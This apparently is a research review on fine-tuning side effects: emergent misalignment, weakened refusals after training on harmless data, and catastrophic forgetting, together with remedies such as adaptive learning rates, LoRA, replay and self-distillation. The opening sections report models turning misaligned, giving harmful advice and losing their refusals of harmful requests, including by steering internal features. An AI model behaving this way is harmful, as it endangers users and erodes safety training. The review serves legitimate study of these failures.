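One explanation is that fine-tuning selects a character. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including malicious and sarcastic ones. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code or give harmful advice, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss on such examples. The character also has views on other subjects, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

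Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. Researchers can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature, which responded to speech by morally questionable characters, was more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them.

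Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Strengthening a single one in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, a larger share than fine-tuning had produced. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so the misalignment depends on which feature is strengthened.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that fine-tuning weakens the model's earlier training in good behaviour, which would make emergent misalignment a kind of forgetting. Two results suggest that forgetting does not fully explain it. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same requests should weaken the earlier training about as much, but it caused almost no misalignment. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

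Losing existing features does seem to play some part. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that other features had become less active in the misaligned models and that reactivating some of them restored good behaviour. Many of those features had only a limited effect when weakened in the original model, which suggests that losing one of them is not enough to cause misalignment.

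The form of the data matters too. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), rewriting the prompts in a different format with the same content can greatly change the effect. Rao and colleagues found that answer length can matter too. They made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on about 40 examples of safe advice. This seemed to cure the model, which stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid cure disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

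The character explanation can fit these results if format and length affect which character the model adopts. That flexibility is a weakness, because the explanation does not predict which harmless-looking features of a dataset will matter.

### How often ordinary data causes misalignment

A company's code contains mistakes, but it rarely resembles a dataset in which every answer is deliberately insecure. Wang and colleagues tested a more realistic case, using 6,000 functions with security flaws that people had written in public projects. Excluding models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Some models became incoherent after only five to ten training steps and then gave misaligned answers too. The flawed code was only slightly worse in this respect than harmless data, so a general breakdown of the model probably caused these answers.

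Text written by people also caused little misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments. They took web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, including stories about villains, and turned them into questions and answers while keeping the original content and tone. Models trained on 500 or 1,000 of these gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model with the highest rate was incoherent in almost a third of its replies. When a language model wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, training on them produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with far less incoherence. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer structure or the model's phrasing made the difference. It is therefore unclear whether a codebase written largely by AI would be as safe to train on as one written by people.

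Models trained on the raw documents often produced text that looked like a web page instead of answering the question. A company that trains a chat model on raw source files is more likely to see this drift in style than malicious behaviour.

However, training on harmless data sometimes causes misalignment too. Gupta and colleagues repeated two experiments in which the data was odd but innocent. A Llama model gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of its coherent responses after training on unpopular tastes in art, and in 4.5% after training on toilet humour. These rates are well above those for ordinary good advice, but small enough that a different marking model could change them considerably.

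### Fewer refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken that behaviour. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Rao and colleagues found that models that had become emergently misaligned showed little change on a standard test of harmful requests.

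Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion weights, though less than training on harmful material did. A likely reason is that such data contains thousands of examples of answering and none of refusing. A dataset of a company's code has the same imbalance.

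*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) tested how sensitive refusals are to the mix of training examples. After a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model was fine-tuned on 20,000 everyday instructions, its answers to harmful requests averaged 2.37 on a harm scale from 0 to 4. A second model, trained with 150 carefully chosen refusals added, less than 1% of the data, averaged 1.19. Both figures come from fine-tuned models, so they do not measure how much fine-tuning worsened the first model's answers.

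The effect can be much larger. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87%. The experiments used recordings selected from larger harmless collections, so a typical sample would probably do less damage.

The audio models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning of text models disrupts the internal mechanism that triggers refusals of harmful requests. In both accounts, fine-tuning suppresses refusal, which would explain why models can recover it so easily.

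Fine-tuning can also make a model's existing faults more frequent, even when nothing in the data resembles them. The version of GPT-4o without refusal training gave misaligned answers to 7% of Wang and colleagues' test questions before they fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning on some harmless datasets written by people raised this rate as much as threefold, mostly because the model gave more of the same kinds of bad answer. A company therefore needs to test the base model's behaviour as well as its own data.

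## Whether the losses can be avoided

In 2024, Kalajdzievski concluded that ordinary fine-tuning can't specialise a model without causing forgetting, because forgetting depends almost entirely on how well the model has learned the narrow dataset. On this view, a remedy that appears to reduce forgetting has only made the model learn less.

### Forgetting as the price of learning

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat for 260 steps, using LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. One dataset was OpenOrca, which pairs instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other was news from September 2023, too recent for the model to have seen.

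He measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on Wikipedia text against the base model's predictions, so a higher figure means more disagreement. Ordinary scores can hide this disagreement. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the base model on just 67.2% of the questions.

When he plotted forgetting against slice loss, the points from all six ranks lay close to a straight line:

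forgetting = s − c × slice loss.

For OpenOrca, c was 1.73 and s was 2.05, so lowering the slice loss by 0.1 raised forgetting by 0.17. For the news articles, c was 1.06 and s was 3.13, and the same improvement raised forgetting by 0.11. Slice loss accounted for 94.5% of the variance in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news articles.

If every way of fine-tuning follows such a line between forgetting and slice loss, the pessimistic conclusion holds. Stopping early reduces forgetting but leaves a higher slice loss. Training fewer weights has the same effect, because a smaller set of added matrices learns more slowly. Both move the model back along the line towards the base model, without reducing forgetting at a given slice loss.

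These runs can't show that the line holds so widely, because they varied only the rank and the number of steps. Kalajdzievski's further tests on OpenOrca produced exceptions. Full fine-tuning and LoRA at very high ranks stayed close to the line, but training only the top three layers and IA3, a method that trains just 1.1 million weights, both caused more forgetting than the line predicted. Across all the added methods, R² fell to 0.185. These exceptions don't give a company a way to reduce forgetting, but they show that slice loss alone does not determine it.

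The measure also counts a corrected mistake as forgetting, because the fine-tuned model no longer agrees with the base model. A remedy could therefore preserve every useful ability and still score badly.

### A lower learning rate

The clearest test of the line is to bring several models to the same slice loss in different ways and compare how much they forget. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at various learning rates until all had the same Spanish loss. The models with lower rates forgot less English, so the learning rate can move a model off the line.

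Smaller steps probably do less damage to the model's other abilities because they overshoot less. A gradient gives a good direction only near the current weights, so a large step overshoots. Later batches then correct only the errors that show up on the narrow dataset, and the damage to other abilities remains.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, derived a limit that fits this account. For a fixed improvement Δ on the slice, and under certain assumptions, the rise in general loss is at most

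k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Lowering the learning rate shrinks only the second term, so the limit never reaches zero. It is an upper limit, and actual forgetting may be well below it.

The effect is large in bigger models too. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tool for a request. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the tool-use score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on a broad set of other tests, compared with the settings that gave the best tool-use score. On chemistry questions, choosing the settings by the chemistry score alone raised that score by 2.2 points and lowered scores elsewhere by a further 7.1. The usual practice of picking the model with the best score on the narrow task can therefore cause much of the forgetting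 that researchers report.

Joshi and colleagues agree with Kalajdzievski that early stopping does not prevent severe forgetting, which began early in their own runs. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the damaging runs from the harmless ones, so a company has to run general tests to find out whether fine-tuning has damaged its model.

The main burden is therefore the search for good settings. Joshi and colleagues start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range. If the general score falls by more than two points, they try lower rates; otherwise, they try higher ones. They keep the run with the highest sum of slice gain and change in general score, then check whether a larger batch improves the result. This took four runs per task instead of the 21 in their full search, and found equally good settings on two tasks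 out of three. Three general benchmarks (exam questions, maths and refusals of harmful requests) were enough to pick the same settings as the full set of benchmarks.

A lower learning rate also makes each run take longer. Marek and colleagues found that, once the rate is low, halving it doubles the number of steps needed without further reducing forgetting.

Low learning rates fail when the narrow dataset requires a large change in the model. On US bar exam questions, Joshi and colleagues' best settings raised the score by 23.3 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 9.9. When they allowed a loss of no more than three points, the gain shrank to 7.3.

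### A rate that follows the loss

Instead of keeping the rate low throughout, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, lower it only while the slice loss is high. Their method, FINCH, sets the rate at each step to

base rate / √(recent average training loss),

up to a fixed maximum. A loss of 4 halves the base rate, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it.

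The formula divides the learning rate by the square root of the loss to keep the limit on forgetting about the same at every step. The change in an old example's probability depends on the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the training text, which is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. A constant rate would therefore allow the most forgetting at the start, when the loss is usually highest.

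Prashant and colleagues tested the method on facts about 200 invented authors, which no base model could have learned. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the authors, followed by the average change in points on four general benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: authors | Qwen3-4B: general | Llama 3 8B: authors | Llama 3 8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
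| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Constant low rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Averaged weights | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| Unlikely tokens masked | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |

FINCH kept nearly the whole gain with almost no forgetting, while the constant low learning rate lost 59% of the gain with Qwen and 45% with Llama. But the researchers chose the settings for the other methods by their scores on the new task, a practice that Joshi and colleagues found so damaging. An intermediate constant rate, chosen by taking the general tests into account, might have closed part of the gap.

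The method requires little beyond a search for the base rate, but it does not prevent every loss. Qwen's stated confidence still became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right, though the decline was smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning. The theory assumes the simplest kind of weight update, whereas the experiments used a version of Adam, which already rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. The good results therefore may not come from the mechanism in the proof. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights.

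### LoRA

LoRA limits a model's change to what two small matrices can express. Biderman and colleagues summed up its effect in the title of their 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. This fits Kalajdzievski's line, since a model that learns less should forget less. LoRA is a remedy only if a model trained with it forgets less than a fully fine-tuned model that has learned the same amount.

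In the experiment on invented authors, LoRA came within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy and avoided roughly a quarter of the forgetting in Qwen and two-fifths in Llama.

LoRA did far worse in two other studies, but these comparisons were less fair to it. Both used the same low learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although LoRA's best rate is about ten times higher. In Marek and colleagues' test on maths text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. Lin and colleagues trained three models to answer medical calculation questions, and the models averaged 18.1% with LoRA and 53.4% with full fine-tuning.

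The amount of data also matters, because LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once its added matrices run out of capacity. Thinking Machines found that when this happens depends on the rank. In a test by Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, at 30,000 examples ranks 1 and 4 had fallen behind, while most higher ranks still matched full fine-tuning.

A rough calculation shows which datasets might be too large for LoRA to store. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. If that also holds for LoRA, the 40 million weights that Giagnorio and colleagues added to Code Llama can store 80 to 160 million bits. If each token carries about one bit of new information, one programmer's 300,000 tokens would fit easily, but WeChat's 401 million would exceed that capacity. Both datasets probably contain less new information than this, because code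 is repetitive and the base model can already predict much of it.

Running out of capacity does not protect against forgetting, since low ranks followed the same line as high ones in Kalajdzievski's runs. LoRA's more dependable advantages are practical. It needs about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines, and a company can remove the added matrices at any time to get the base model back.

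### Averaging the old and new weights

Another way to limit the change is to fine-tune as usual and then go part of the way back. Each weight becomes

(1 − a) × old weight + a × new weight,

with a between 0 and 1. For LoRA this just means multiplying BA by a, so a company can try several values without retraining.

In an ideal case, averaging the base and fine-tuned models removes more of the forgetting than of the gain. Suppose that, along the line between the two models, general loss is lowest at the base model, slice loss is lowest at the fine-tuned model, and each rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point. An average with weight a on the fine-tuned model then has a² of the forgetting and 1 − (1 − a)² of the gain. Halfway between the models, the average has a quarter of the forgetting and three-quarters of the gain.

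*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining a base language model with its fine-tuned version preserves general knowledge. But a particular model's results can differ greatly from the ideal curve. On Lin and colleagues' medical questions, averaging the two models raised the general score from 69.2% to 72.7% but cut the medical score from 53.4% to 19.8%. On the invented authors, averaging kept most of the gain but caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

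The medical result may reflect the difference between loss and accuracy. In a model averaged halfway between the original and the fine-tuned one, the right answer can be much more probable than before and still not be the model's first choice. The extra forgetting on the authors is harder to explain, but choosing settings by the author score alone would favour averages that stay close to a heavily altered model. Averaging takes almost no effort to try, and these results are a reason to test it on both kinds of task before relying on it.

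### Why likely text moves a model less

Changing the training data can also reduce forgetting, because some text changes the weights much more than other text. The model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the true token has probability p, training raises its score with a gradient of size 1 − p. The gradient is 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 0.95 when p is 0.05.

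When a model trains on text it wrote itself, the upward and downward pushes on each token's score cancel on average. A token with probability p appears in a fraction p of cases, and its score then gets an upward push of 1 − p. In the other 1 − p of cases, another token appears and the score gets a downward push of p. The average push is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

Lin and colleagues link this to the learning rate. In their analysis, the largest step that keeps forgetting within a set amount is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of unlikely tokens per example, so quadrupling the number of unlikely tokens halves the largest safe step. When they trained models to output only a product category, without the reasoning, a learning rate five times higher worked about as well as the lower one.

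### Replay without the original data

Mixing in 1% of pretraining text greatly reduced forgetting in the Apple experiments, but most companies can't get the text their base model was trained on. Marek and colleagues instead generate text resembling the pretraining data by giving the base model only the marker that opens a document and letting it continue. Samples from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct included the start of a medical trial report, a passage about Cinderella and some Python.

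Each fine-tuning step uses a batch of slice data and a smaller batch of this replay text. The program compares the model's next-token probabilities on the replay text with those of a frozen copy of the base model and penalizes any difference. The penalty starts at zero because the two models are identical at first. As the slice data begins to change the model's other predictions, the penalty pushes them back toward the base model's.

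In their largest test, Marek and colleagues trained the Llama model on about 200,000 examples of the chip-design language Verilog. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of this drop. The penalty worked equally well with text used to pretrain another model, OLMo 3. But training on the OLMo text as extra data, without the penalty, caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because Llama then had a second unfamiliar kind of text to learn. The penalty is therefore the better choice for a company that uses another developer's data.

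With replay, models also no longer fell on Kalajdzievski's line. In the English and Spanish experiments, replay prevented the forgetting that a high learning rate would otherwise cause. It requires generating the text once and then processing an extra batch at each step, by default a quarter the size of the slice batch. Since a high rate needs fewer steps, training can still finish sooner than at a low rate.

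The method fails when a model has no spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights that had trained on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per weight, could not do well on both languages. Strengthening the penalty preserved its English but worsened its Spanish. This may matter to a company choosing a small model for fast code completion, because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. The Verilog test measured only knowledge, so it doesn't show whether replay preserves a model's refusals or its ability to follow instructions.

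### Putting the answers in the model's own words

A company can also make the slice data more familiar to the model. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to do this. The first has the model answer each training question up to 32 times and keeps only the correct answers. The second has the model rephrase the reference answer. The third, which takes the least compute, leaves the reference answers unchanged but masks tokens with a predicted probability below 0.4, so that they don't count towards the loss. This masked about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens.

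The table shows the percentage change in Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores, relative to the base model, after training on Python or maths problems.

| Training answers | Python training: Python | Python training: other tasks | Maths training: maths | Maths training: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −2.2 | −34.7 | −17.8 | −14.1 |
| Model's own correct answers | +1.6 | +3.1 | +9.6 | +0.3 |
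| Rephrased answers | −9.6 | −5.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Reference answers, unlikely tokens masked | +3.2 | −0.2 | +6.4 | −0.3 |

All three methods removed most of the forgetting. Preparing the Python data took 16.8 GPU-hours for the model's own answers, 37 minutes for rephrasing and under five minutes for masking.

Training on the reference answers made the model worse even at the task they came from, so this experiment is mostly about avoiding damage to an existing skill and gives little evidence about learning something new. On the invented authors, masking left Qwen at 53.8%, barely above the base model's 53.5%, because the tokens it removed were the new facts. In private code, masking would likewise remove names such as "loadClientDossier".

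Lin and colleagues' method reduces the weight of unlikely tokens instead of removing them, and increases it again as the model learns to predict them. On the medical questions, the method raised the general score from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered the medical score from 53.4% to 50.1%. Fine-tuning for private names and facts depends on the unlikely tokens, so FINCH, which keeps them and slows the updates, looks more suitable.

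### Training on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers throughout training. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this preserved earlier abilities much better than ordinary fine-tuning did, while reaching similar performance on the new task.

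They attribute the difference to how far the model moves from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two on the new task. Many different answers can solve a problem, and reinforcement learning favours those the model is already fairly likely to give. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model towards the answers in the examples, even if it was unlikely to give them before. Two models can therefore perform equally well on a task after changing by very different amounts.

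In the *RL's Razor* experiments, this divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, equivalent to an R² of 0.27. It also reports that models forgot less under ordinary fine-tuning when the training answers came from a model undergoing reinforcement learning. Much of reinforcement learning's benefit may therefore come from the answers used in training rather than the algorithm.

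Joshi and colleagues question how much of reinforcement learning's advantage is real. They recreated a case from *Retaining by Doing* in which ordinary fine-tuning of a Llama model on exam questions had caused heavy forgetting. With different settings, ordinary fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning's score with essentially no loss on other tasks.

They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, which learns from example answers but trains on the model's own attempts. The model first writes an answer to a question. A slowly updated copy of the model, with the example answer in its prompt, then computes probabilities for each token of that attempt, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The table gives the changes, in points, for Qwen2.5-7B, with the settings for both methods chosen to balance gain and forgetting.

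| New task | Ordinary: gain | Ordinary: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates, so a company is less likely to do serious damage by choosing a bad one. The tool-use result is less certain because the test had only 97 examples, and the researchers used those same examples to choose the settings.

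Both methods require the model to generate answers during training, which takes much more compute than training on existing ones. In a reinforcement learning run by Thinking Machines, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems.

They also depend on what the base model can already do. Chargeishvili's base model wrote no working Form programs for his open-ended tasks, so training that rewarded working code would have had nothing to reward. Self-distillation can avoid this problem only if the model can use an example in its prompt. Neither method is well suited to teaching an arbitrary function name, because only one answer is right and the base model almost never produces it.

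### Keeping the base model available

A company can also avoid the loss by using the base model for everything outside the slice. With LoRA, one server can hold a single copy of the base weights and several sets of added matrices. A code editor could send completion requests from the company's repositories to the fine-tuned version and all other requests to the base model.

This fails when a single request needs both models' abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses the two models in turn. The fine-tuned model answers first. The base model then writes the final response, given the request, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

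They tried this with 19 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. In the eight pairs specialised in coding, the base models solved an average of 20.1% of competition-style problems and the fine-tuned models 55.5%. The combination solved 53.4%, keeping 94% of the gain. On a test of following instructions, the base models averaged 75.0%, the fine-tuned models 45.1% and the combination 74.8%.

In another test, models fine-tuned on English descriptions of meals had to estimate nutrients and reply in the language of the request. The base models used the right language 77.3% of the time, the fine-tuned models 1.9% and the combination 73.7%. The combination also kept most of the improvement in the estimates. Giving either model its own earlier answer did not combine the two abilities, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the result.

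Every request now needs two answers in sequence, which is a serious drawback for code completion, where speed is one of fine-tuning's advantages over retrieval. The result also depends on how well the base model uses the first answer. When maths problems came with formatting rules, a 7-billion-weight base model often returned only the final answer and broke the rules, while a 32-billion-weight model did this much less often. None of the tests used private code, where a base model might wrongly change an internal function name it doesn't recognise.

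### The remedies compared

The results below come from different models and tests, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies. Changes are in points unless marked as percentages of the base model's score.

| Remedy and test | On the slice | Elsewhere | Added cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower constant rate (Joshi and colleagues, chemistry) | +34.6 | −1.4 | Several trial runs with general tests | Slices that demand a large change |
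| Rate that follows the loss (Prashant and colleagues, invented authors, Qwen) | +29.8 | +0.1 | Search for a base rate | Confidence still becomes less reliable; untested above 8 billion weights |
| LoRA (same test) | +28.8 | −7.4 | None; uses less compute | Limited protection; low ranks fall behind on large datasets |
| Averaged weights (same test) | +29.0 | −15.7 | Almost none | Unpredictable on both kinds of task |
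| Self-generated replay (Marek and colleagues, Verilog) | Improved | Almost no loss | Generating text; an extra batch per step | Small models with no spare capacity |
| Model's own correct answers (Wu and colleagues, Python) | +1.6% | +3.1% | 16.8 GPU-hours | Tasks the base model can't do |
| Masking unlikely tokens (same test) | +3.2% | −0.2% | Under 5 GPU-minutes | New names and facts |
| Self-distillation (Joshi and colleagues, bar exam) | +26.7 | −5.4 | Generating answers during training | Examples the model can't use from its prompt |
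| Fine-tuned answer in the base model's prompt (Tang and colleagues, coding) | +33.3 | −0.2 on following instructions | Two answers per request | Tools that need speed; weak base models |
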